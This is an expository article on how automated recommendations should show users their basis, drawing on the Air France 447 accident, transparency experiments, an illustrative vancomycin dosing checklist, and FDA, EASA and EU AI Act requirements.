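# Explaining automated recommendations: what users must be shown, and how a machine can choose it

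## Why people who rely on a recommendation need to know its basis

An automated recommendation is an action or judgment that a machine proposes and that a person may accept, change or reject. For example, hospital software proposes a dose, a cockpit display shows a pilot which way to move the aircraft's nose, a bank's fraud monitor flags a payment, and an AI assistant suggests new wording for a contract. The person still decides and is usually still responsible for the outcome. Since the medical expert systems of the 1970s, researchers have studied how machines should explain their recommendations, and this work now spans human-factors engineering, decision theory and machine learning.

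The *basis* of a recommendation consists of the inputs, the reasoning that leads from them to the advice, the assumptions in that reasoning, and the evidence that advice of this kind tends to be right. An explanation shows the user part of this basis.

*Appropriate reliance* means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong recommendations, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones. The same person can do both, and a warning that reduces overreliance can easily cause underreliance. *Automation bias* is the narrower tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. If a doctor accepts a system's wrong diagnosis but would have reached the same one on her own, automation bias did not cause her mistake. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation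 bias.

People want explanations for different purposes, and what an explanation should contain depends on the purpose. A full log of the calculation would help an inquiry, for example, but a pilot with ten seconds to act could not use it. A nurse about to give a drug wants to judge whether the dose is right for this patient, so she needs the facts of the case immediately. Over some months she also wants to learn when to trust the software, so she needs to see its reasons alongside what later happened to the patients. If a patient comes to harm, she or the hospital must answer for the decision, which requires a record that someone else can read a year later.

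### Facts that never reached the machine

The main argument for showing users the basis of a recommendation is that users at the scene often have information that the machine was not given. They can apply it properly only if they can see what information the machine used.

Suppose a program recommends the full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The nurse knows the patient has vomited since morning and drunk almost nothing, which can quickly impair the kidneys. If the screen shows only the dose, she can't tell whether the program accounted for this. If it also shows that the program relied on a three-day-old blood test for kidney function, she knows it did not, and she can ask for a new test before giving the drug.

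Now suppose the blood test is an hour old. The reading already reflects the dehydration, so a nurse who cuts the dose because of the vomiting counts the same fact twice and gives too little. She knows about the vomiting in both cases, but the right action differs. To know which case she is in, she needs to know the age of the test, which is part of the recommendation's basis.

This argument holds only if the user knows something relevant that the recommendation does not already reflect, the explanation reveals that gap, and she has time to act on it. She must also be right about what her extra information implies. When these conditions fail, an explanation may still help her learn about the system or answer for the decision, but it does little to improve the decision itself.

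The benefit of knowing a recommendation's basis depends on which recommendations the user rejects. Suppose a model is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a user who rejects a wrong recommendation then finds the right answer.

| What the user does | Errors caught (of 15) | Right answers overridden (of 85) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Sees the reasons and uses them well | 9 | 3 | 91 |
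| Sees the reasons and grows too suspicious | 9 | 12 | 82 |
| Overrides 12 cases at random | 1.8 on average | 10.2 on average | 76.6 on average |

The user who reaches 91 and the one who overrides at random both reject twelve recommendations, but only the first picks the right twelve. The over-suspicious user catches as many errors as the user who reaches 91, but still does worse than someone who accepts every recommendation.

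In general, let *p* be the model's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong recommendations that the user rejects, and *f* the share of its right ones that she rejects. Her final accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*, which exceeds *p* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a model that is right 85% of the time, she must be at least 5.7 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the table, the good user's ratio of 17 meets this threshold and the suspicious user's ratio of 4.25 does not. The threshold rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and to 99 at 99%, so the more accurate the model is, the better the user must be at telling wrong recommendations from right ones for her overrides to improve accuracy.

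This counts all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are. If accepting a wrong answer does over a third more harm than overriding a good one, the nine errors the suspicious user catches outweigh the twelve good answers she rejects. Trials have had mixed results on whether explanations help real users tell good answers from bad ones as well as the good case assumes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The main source on the accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. One of the pilots' instruments gave recommendations, and it was very hard to see what they were based on. Much of what the investigators found has little to do with recommendations, including ice in the speed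 sensors, a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude, and a breakdown in the crew's cooperation.

The flight director draws two green bars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows which way to pitch the aeroplane, and the vertical bar shows which way to roll it. When they form a centred cross, the aeroplane is on the path that the computers have calculated. That path depends on the mode. In an altitude mode, the bars guide the pilot to a chosen height, and in vertical-speed mode, to a chosen rate of climb or descent. The bars look the same in both modes. The mode appears separately, as abbreviations on a panel called the flight mode annunciator.

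At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up much too sharply for that altitude. The flight director needs two airspeed sources that agree, and its bars disappeared when it lost them. Nobody had switched it off, so the bars returned automatically whenever two sources agreed again for about a second.

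The bars disappeared and reappeared several times. At 2:10:17 they returned in an altitude mode. At 2:10:26 they returned in vertical-speed mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 2:10:47 until 2:11:40 they were in that mode with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. No pilot had selected a climb, and neither pilot ever called out the change of mode. A pilot who thought the bars were guiding him back to his cruising level would have been looking at an instruction to keep climbing.

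The other copilot had meanwhile noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, so the crew knew enough that they could have recognized the command as a bad one. If the bars had carried a plain label, such as "target: climb", the conflict with "descend" would have been visible, though the two startled men might still have missed it.

The stall warning began four seconds after the bars settled and lasted 54 seconds. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aeroplane up, and the pilot must push the nose down. For most of the warning, the bars showed commands that conflicted with this, beginning with a slight nose-up command, and the pilot kept pulling back.

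Nobody can establish how far the pilot was obeying the flight director bars. The BEA thought it likely that he had tried to follow them, and that the stall warning had seemed less believable because the bars agreed with his own inputs. It also pointed out that bars that disappear and come back seem more credible, since their return implies that they are now valid. In its recommendations, however, it wrote more cautiously that it was "not sure" the crew had followed the bars, or had even noticed them come and go. In its list of causes, it gave the flight director as one of several possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning. The flight recorder had not stored the position of the bars, so the investigators had to recalculate it, and for part of the time they could only set limits on where the bars had been.

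Press accounts were less careful. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) gave the strongest reading in its headline, and The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* called the flight director broken. The BEA's account describes no breakdown, and the bars reappeared because the flight director was designed to bring them back.

Two other systems in the same cockpit also did not show their basis. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the fault screen did not mention airspeed and listed only the consequences: autopilot lost, automatic thrust lost, flight controls in a reduced mode. The pilots worked out within about eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they never connected this with the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included turning the flight director off.

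The stall warning was worse, because it stopped in the middle of the stall. Its designers had made it fall silent when all measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air need a strong airflow. The measured speeds dropped below that limit as the aeroplane fell. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. It was silent because the system had no valid measurement, but a pilot with no direct display of the angle could easily conclude that the stall was over. The BEA judged that the aeroplane was doubtless beyond recovery by then, so this cannot count as the cause of the crash.

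The flight director's mode was displayed the whole time, but the BEA thought that reading the mode display was neither instinctive nor natural under that workload. It asked the European regulator to consider making pilots re-engage the flight director by hand, which would prompt them to check the mode, and having the bars either disappear or show suitable commands whenever the stall warning sounds. It also asked for a study of a dedicated warning for the kind of fault the computers detected that night. Only this warning would add information to the cockpit, while the other changes would remove a recommendation or withhold it until someone had checked its basis.

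### What physicians asked for in 1981

Long before the accident, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) measured how much doctors wanted reasons from computer programs that give clinical advice. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, they surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who had not. The physicians rated fifteen possible demands on such programs from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

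In Teach and Shortliffe's study of what physicians demand of medical computer systems, the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions to the doctor ranked first, with a mean rating of 1.42. Portability was second, at 1.14. The demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth of fifteen, at −0.45, above only the idea that the system should become the standard for acceptable practice. After a tutorial, the participants demanded more of such systems overall, but the relative importance of the items did not change. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. They also advised adapting explanations to what each user already knows.

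The physicians may have ranked "Never make an incorrect diagnosis" low simply because it describes perfection, which no colleague achieves. Nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, so the ranking doesn't measure that trade-off. Teach and Shortliffe assumed that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself, so they treated high accuracy as a requirement too.

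The sample has limits too. Only 41% of the doctors outside the tutorial returned the form, and everyone surveyed either had ties to one university or had chosen to attend a course on computers. Teach and Shortliffe conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, though elsewhere in the chapter they saw no reason to expect a very different result nationwide. Above all, the survey measured what doctors said they wanted from programs that most of them had never used. It is good evidence that doctors would resist unexplained advice, but it did not test whether explained advice leads to better treatment.

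### The case for accuracy first

Some writers think doctors should judge a system by its measured performance rather than by whether it can give a plausible explanation. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that medicine has never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium acts in mood disorders remains uncertain. Other treatments had strong theoretical support but turned out to be useless or harmful in proper trials. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate system because it is opaque will harm patients.

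In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticized the common practice of attaching an explanation to a single prediction after the model has made it. A heat map over a chest X-ray, for instance, marks the region that influenced the output, but it does not show what in that region mattered or whether the model should have responded to it. The doctor assumes the model responded to whatever she would have looked for herself, and is reassured. They thought such methods were useful to developers and auditors studying how a model behaves in general, but preferred thorough validation for decisions about individual patients.

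Both arguments are strong against a certain kind of explanation, but neither fully applies to the nurse with the vomiting patient. If a validation study shows that the program is right in 85 cases of 100, she knows how often to expect an error but not which cases are wrong. Her knowledge of this patient could help her judge whether this is one of them, and she can use it only if she can see the inputs.

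The comparison with drugs also supports telling users part of a recommendation's basis. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works still knows which patients were in the trials, which conditions rule the drug out and what else her patient is taking. The equivalent facts about a recommendation are the cases on which the developers tested the system and the data it used for that recommendation. These are as much a part of its basis as the system's inner reasoning. London himself wanted regulators to restrict such systems to the tasks they had been validated for, and users can keep to that limit only if they know what it is.

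Ghassemi and her colleagues criticize heat maps as uncertain reconstructions of what went on inside a model. The age of a blood test or the mode of a flight director is a plain fact about the system and can be displayed without any reconstruction. The researchers' worry about false reassurance still applies, since a true statement can also make people trust a wrong recommendation more than they should. Track records can mislead in the same way. The flight director guides pilots well on an enormous number of ordinary flights, and a pilot who judged it by its record alone would have followed the bars on Air France 447.

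The objection does hold when the model is almost always right and the user has no information of her own. If the model is right 99 times in 100, her interventions help only if she is more than 99 times as likely to reject an error as a correct answer. Hardly anyone can do that by reading reasons. The part of the basis most worth showing her is the validation record, with a clear statement of the conditions under which it holds.

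## What an explanation should contain

The nurse deciding on a dose needed to know a fact about an input, the age of a blood test, while the pilots of Air France 447 needed to know one about the goal, that the flight director was guiding them into a climb. To find such facts before their absence causes harm, a designer can go through each part of the basis of a recommendation and ask what a user might need to know about it.

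| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Recommended action and its alternatives | What should I do, and what else could I do? |
| Goal | What is the advice for? |
| Inputs, with their source and age | What information went into it? |
| Link from inputs to recommendation | Why this action, and why not another? |
| Uncertainty | How sure is the result in this case? |
| Missing or suspect data | What is absent, or possibly wrong? |
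| Projected outcomes | What will happen if I accept, and if I don't? |
| Past performance and its limits | How often is such advice right, and in which cases? |

Few users have time for all eight at once, so someone has to rank them for each situation. In some fields, the law determines part of the list.

An explanation needs a separate entry for missing data, because a list of inputs shows only what the program used. A reader will notice a gap only if she already knows what should be there. The explanation also needs separate entries for uncertainty and past performance, because an overall success rate does not show which cases are doubtful.

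*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of question that explanations of AI output can answer: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. These questions suit any output, including a search result. Someone who must accept or reject advice also needs to know what information the machine lacked and how often it is wrong, which none of the six questions covers directly.

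### Purpose, process and performance

Much of the checklist grew out of research on trust in automation. In a 2004 review of that research, John Lee and Katrina See divided what people need to know about an automated system into purpose, process and performance. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, summarizes the three. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people now use it as intended. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goal. Performance is how well the system works now and has worked in the past.

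A user needs all three, but experience provides only some of them. A pilot learns from ordinary flights how well the flight director performs, but not which mode it is in now or that it was not designed to recover an aeroplane from a stall.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned these ideas into a guide for display designers in 2014, the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* (SAT) model. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around her. In the engineer Mica Endsley's account, it means perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model applies the same three steps to a software agent or robot:

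- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goal and proposed action.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints and trade-offs that went into the plan.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: predicted results, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, stress that the levels are independent, so a display can include one and skip another. Chen's group had suggested that a user short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this, though it seems sensible for a pilot with ten seconds to decide.

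Chen and colleagues expect level 2 to help operators in the same way that seeing the inputs helps the nurse. Suppose a planning agent lists three constraints that shaped its route. An operator who has read the latest intelligence reports may see that the third no longer matters and tell the agent to drop it. Without the list, she would not know that the route was worse than it needed to be.

The model has no separate level for missing data. A designer could put it under uncertainty, but a nurse who reads "probability of success: 80%" can't tell from it that nobody has tested the patient's kidneys since Monday.

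A user who had a different action in mind wants to know why the machine did not choose hers. A *contrastive explanation* addresses this by comparing the recommendation with a named alternative. In a 2009 experiment, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding of the system. Participants who were told why the system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not acted otherwise understood it less well, though they still performed adequately.

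This supports giving the "why" first when teaching someone how a system works. It is weaker evidence for doing so with a doctor choosing between two drugs, because the participants had to understand a system, not decide whether to take its advice.

### Planning for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the SAT model. College students played the operator of a group of unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a planning agent offered a first choice, Plan A, and a second choice, Plan B. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of each eight.

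The basic display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, such as how fast the vehicles were and how well they suited the task. The third also marked what was uncertain, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and faded icons on the map.

Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and how far the second improved on the basic one. Subtracting that improvement from the second display's rates gives the basic display's rates in the table. The last column combines the acceptance and rejection rates, given that five plans in eight were right.

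| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

With all three displays, participants did better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every first choice. The reasoning helped them accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The uncertainty information raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points but did not reliably change how often they accepted right plans. Neither response time nor workload went up.

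The agent made mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent, which participants received in separate messages. Showing the basis for a plan ought to help most when users know something the agent doesn't, as they did here. The explanations were also always accurate, even when the plan was wrong. An agent that gave false reasons for bad plans would be a harder test.

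The agent was also wrong far more often than a useful product would be. When participants saw the reasoning, they were about 5.2 times as likely to reject a wrong plan as a right one. With the uncertainty added, they were about 7.4 times as likely. If a program is right 85% of the time, this ratio must exceed 5.7 for users to do better than they would by accepting every plan, so only the display with the uncertainty would have helped. Participants would probably have behaved differently with a better agent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a gain in the laboratory can disappear when the advice improves.

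In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, a follow-up with a modified interface, Stowers, Barnes and colleagues (2020) also found that participants made the best decisions with the fullest display. Perceived workload did not rise significantly, but this time participants took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. The 2020 abstract describes three displays: a basic one, one with reasoning, and one with reasoning and uncertainty. However, Chen and colleagues, writing earlier about the same programme, describe a series that began with reasoning, then added projected outcomes, then uncertainty. This discrepancy makes it hard to say how much the projections contributed.

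The same difficulty affects the whole field. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that all of them added information cumulatively. If the fullest display performs best, the last item added may have produced the benefit by itself, or it may have helped only because the earlier items were also shown.

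Daronnat et al. (2022) gave 180 people different visual explanations in an online task. Explanations at the first level of situation awareness improved performance, while those at the second level increased trust. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports an experiment in which some participants saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. They relied on the advice less when the automation was less confident, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A statement like "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" may be more useful than a general confidence label, because the user can compare it with what she knows about the fog.

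### When more information made things worse

An experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that advises on routes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, shows how one extra fact can cancel the benefit of giving a reason. Chen and colleagues describe three versions of the agent's message. The first recommended a change of route, the second added the reason, dense fog ahead, and the third also gave the time of the report the agent had relied on, as "1 hour".

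Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Those who saw both the reason and the time did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Chen and colleagues thought the time was ambiguous. Fog may or may not have cleared after an hour, and the participants had little else to judge by.

Showing the nurse the age of the blood test is still useful, because she knows that a three-day-old result can't reflect this morning's vomiting. Some users may not make that connection, so it is safer to show the age together with its consequence, for example "taken three days ago, so it does not reflect recent fluid loss".

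In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants also had information about both routes. The agent's reasons then helped little, and people who described themselves as prone to complacency performed worse when they were given those reasons. Reasons are less useful to someone who can already see the facts, and they may lead some users to stop checking the facts themselves.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a better result for explaining causes in Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear control room. Operators reported better situation awareness when spoken messages included both the equipment failure and its cause, but not when they included only the failure. The fault screen on Air France 447 also left out the cause, listing the lost functions without mentioning airspeed. In a later experiment, the researchers showed the activities of plant-wide automation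 on separate displays. This brought no clear benefit, and the operators detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant.

Across the 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance when people responded to proposals or supervised a system, usually without extra workload. Twelve experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and more than half of the experiments were military. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

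Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ on whether transparency improves performance. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, along with greater dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The findings may well differ because the two analyses pooled different tasks and different kinds of information under the name "transparency". *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites a smaller accuracy benefit than Sargent's from its research group's earlier experiments, in which transparency improved how accurately people used the automation by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

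Relying more on automated advice helps only when the advice is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually makes people more accurate in accepting and rejecting advice, but in some studies made them less accurate because they agreed too readily. The separate rates for right and wrong advice in Mercado's experiment are therefore more informative than a single score for trust or reliance.

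### Help that is not a recommendation

In all these experiments, the extra information is meant to support a recommendation, but a machine can also show a person useful information and leave the decision to her. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and the guidelines often don't settle the matter.

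The researchers call each piece of AI-derived information a *reasoning cue*. They built eight types by searching the records of about 30,000 intensive-care patients for the 100 most similar to the present one. Two cues showed which features were typical of those patients and which were unusual. Two showed the overall chance of a bad outcome and whether that chance was different for patients who received a particular treatment. Two showed what other clinicians had done and whether they had mostly agreed. The last two were a treatment plan that simply appeared on the screen and a plan marked as best, which is the conventional recommendation.

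Sivaraman and colleagues observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud while deciding on four difficult cases, three of them with some form of AI display. Different cues tended to affect different steps in the doctors' thinking. Some helped them make sense of contradictory signs, some led them to consider alternatives, and others helped them settle on a plan. The doctors valued a cue when it fitted the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew.

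This is good evidence about how doctors use such information, but the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better, and each combination of case and display had only five or six decisions. The risk cues also need careful interpretation. If similar patients who received a drug died more often, the drug may have harmed them, or doctors may have given it to them because they looked sicker in ways the records did not capture.

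An experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles suggests otherwise. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the additional information separately. Participants decided faster and more accurately when they had a recommendation. They seemed to examine the additional information more closely without a recommendation, but that information improved their decisions only when they had one.

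The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The vehicle task had a best answer that the software could usually calculate, so a recommendation was very informative. In sepsis, experts disagree about the best plan, and a machine's recommendation may help a doctor less than seeing an unusual feature she had missed. Designers can therefore also use the checklist to decide what to show when the machine has no recommendation good enough to make.

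### The checklist filled in

In the example of the nurse with the vomiting patient, the drug might be vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. The dosing program aims for a certain *exposure*, which is the concentration of the drug in the blood added up over a day. It equals the daily dose divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. The table uses invented but realistic figures for a 70-year-old man. The last column gives, for each item, an error that could go unnoticed if the screen left it out.

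| Item | What the screen shows | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action and alternatives | Give 1,000 mg every 12 hours. Alternative: order a new kidney test and ask the doctor about the next dose. | The nurse doubts the dose, sees no other option and withholds the drug without telling anyone, so the infection goes untreated. |
| Goal | Exposure of 400 to 600, for a serious bloodstream infection. | The doctors ruled out that infection this morning, but the patient still gets the dose for it. |
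| Inputs | Age 70, weight 80 kg, kidney blood test from Monday, three days ago. | An old test result passes for a new one. |
| Link | Age, weight and the test give a clearance of 4 litres an hour. 2,000 mg a day ÷ 4 = 500. | She asks for a lower dose because he is old, although the calculation already allows for his age. |
| Uncertainty | Likely exposure: 350 to 700. | She takes 500 as exact and sees no need to check the drug level in his blood. |
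| Missing or suspect data | No kidney test since Monday. Fluid loss not included. Weight reported by the patient. | She has recorded the vomiting in his notes and assumes that the program allowed for it. |
| Projected outcomes | If clearance has halved, exposure will be about 1,000, which could damage the kidneys. | She sees that the test is old but thinks it makes little difference. |
| Past performance and limits | Predictions were close for 75 of 100 test patients, all with stable kidney function. | She trusts a good record that does not cover patients like this one. |

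Some entries protect against the same accident at different points. The date of the test shows that the result is old, the missing-data entry shows that nothing newer has replaced it, and the projected outcome shows why that matters. A nurse with only a few seconds could read all three in one line: "Kidney test is three days old and does not reflect recent fluid loss; if clearance has halved, this dose is twice what he needs." That line would not help a patient whose diagnosis had changed that morning, because the entry that matters for him is the goal.

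## What regulators and courts require to be shown

Some of the checklist drawn from research is also law, and which parts apply depends on who receives the explanation. The nurse with the vomiting patient needs to know the basis for a recommendation before she acts on it. A man whose bank has refused him a loan is the subject of a recommendation that someone else has already acted on. He wants to know whether the data were right, whether he can contest the decision and what would have changed it.

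Rules on clinical software and aviation mostly concern people like the nurse. Data-protection and credit law give rights to people like the loan applicant. The EU's AI Act has provisions for both.

### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include much diagnostic and treatment software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and support the professional's decision without directing it. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the program.

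This is a condition for an exemption, so a program that doesn't show its basis is still legal, but the FDA oversees it as a device. The vancomycin program in the nurse's case might be a device whatever it displayed, because it recommends one specific dose and the exemption mainly covers lists of options.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. It is not binding, and companies may meet the test in other ways. The agency recommends four groups of information and applies them to a hypothetical program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease.

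| Group | What the FDA recommends giving | The kidney-disease program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | Treatment options for clinicians who have the time and training to understand the guidelines |
| Inputs | The medical information the program needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record, with requirements for data quality |
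| Development and testing | The general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, in plain language | A description of the algorithm and its validation, and the names of the guidelines it follows |
| This patient | Relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data | How the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and whether any expected information was missing |

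The first three groups can go in the labelling, which a doctor might read once. The facts about the patient belong in the output because they change with every recommendation.

Suppose the program lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood, as an option for a 60-year-old man. Scars from earlier surgery can make this treatment unsuitable. The screen shows that he meets the guideline's criteria, including "no major abdominal surgery". If his doctor knows that he had such an operation abroad, she can see which criterion he doesn't actually meet. If she doesn't know, she needs the screen to show whether his record states that he had no such surgery or lacks a surgical history. If the program marks the history as missing, she has a reason to ask him.

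The FDA also describes programs that fail. One, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor can't see which facts from the record it uses, which of them most influenced the result, or how the training cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. Without that breakdown, she can't tell whether even a training set this large included enough patients like hers.

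Two other examples are similar programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program qualifies as a non-device because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program names its inputs clearly but provides neither, so it remains a device. Disclosing the inputs is not enough if the doctor can't follow how they lead to the recommendation.

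The FDA advises developers to prioritize the most decision-relevant information so that they don't overload users, and to make further detail available as appropriate. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. The agency gives no method for determining which information is most relevant, though it notes that some developers may need to test their design with users.

The FDA's general list also leaves out old data. Its four groups cover missing, corrupted and unexpected data, but not, for example, a kidney test that is three days old. In its example of a lung disease program that uses a patient's daily step count, however, the agency does want the user to see the date of the measurements. A maker could reasonably treat the age of any important input as one of the "knowns/unknowns" that the FDA wants on the screen.

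### Decisions that cannot wait

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the test no matter how much it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings. It therefore classes an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, along with a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. It would not enforce device rules against a similar program that estimates the general risk of future cardiovascular events.

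The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical use failed the criterion requiring software to support a decision without directing it. The 6 January version moved this limit to the criterion about reviewing the basis for a recommendation. A commentary in the National Law Review noted that the agency had left a reference to urgent decisions in the old place, possibly by oversight. The reissue deleted such a reference without changing the policy. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the agency has still not defined "time-critical".

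For urgent decisions, the regulator must check the software instead of the clinician. This makes sense because a doctor with seconds to act can't assess a validation study. She might still benefit from seeing the basis for a recommendation, since one line about an old blood test could save her patient. The maker can still show that basis, but doing so no longer gains it an exemption.

### Aviation: how much, when and for whom

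In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released the second issue of a concept paper on artificial intelligence, covering systems that assist people or work with them in a team (AIN, 2024). EASA thinks existing design rules are enough for a system that only improves a traffic display, but it expects a system to give explanations once it proposes something, such as a different airport to land at. Its approach to explanations also has to account for the urgency of many cockpit decisions.

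The company applying for approval must first decide, for each relevant output, what kind of explanation the user needs. The explanation must be clear and let the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests including the goal, the assumptions behind the system's training, the reasoning, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-offs between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. The flight director bars on Air France 447 had no label giving the goal. The sources matter because two pilots may be using different weather data.

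The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much people trust the system. A novice may need a longer explanation than an expert, and anyone needs a shorter one in an emergency. Users may be able to set the amount themselves, or the system may adjust it within limits the designers fixed.

EASA's advice on trust is less convincing. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept fewer details, while those with low trust may ask for more. But what users will accept can differ from what they need. A pilot who trusts the system too much is most likely to follow a wrong recommendation, and giving him less information removes a chance to notice the error.

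EASA wants pilots to know about an action beforehand if it will affect the flight. If a system can lower the landing gear, for instance, the crew should know first, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft performs. The system can give information about a long-term strategy while carrying it out. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows one afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail when they need it. Training is part of the explanation too, since pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour themselves.

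EASA separately asks applicants to record enough data to reconstruct what the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with its users were before an accident. The flight recorder on Air France 447 kept no such record of the flight director bars.

These objectives are guidance for future approvals. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation.

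### The AI Act's rules for people who use a system

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, including many used in medicine, employment and credit. Article 13 requires the company that provides a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

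Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and reject that output when they need to. Neither article lists the facts that must appear with each recommendation, so a hospital could receive good instructions for a dosing program that shows a blood test result without its date.

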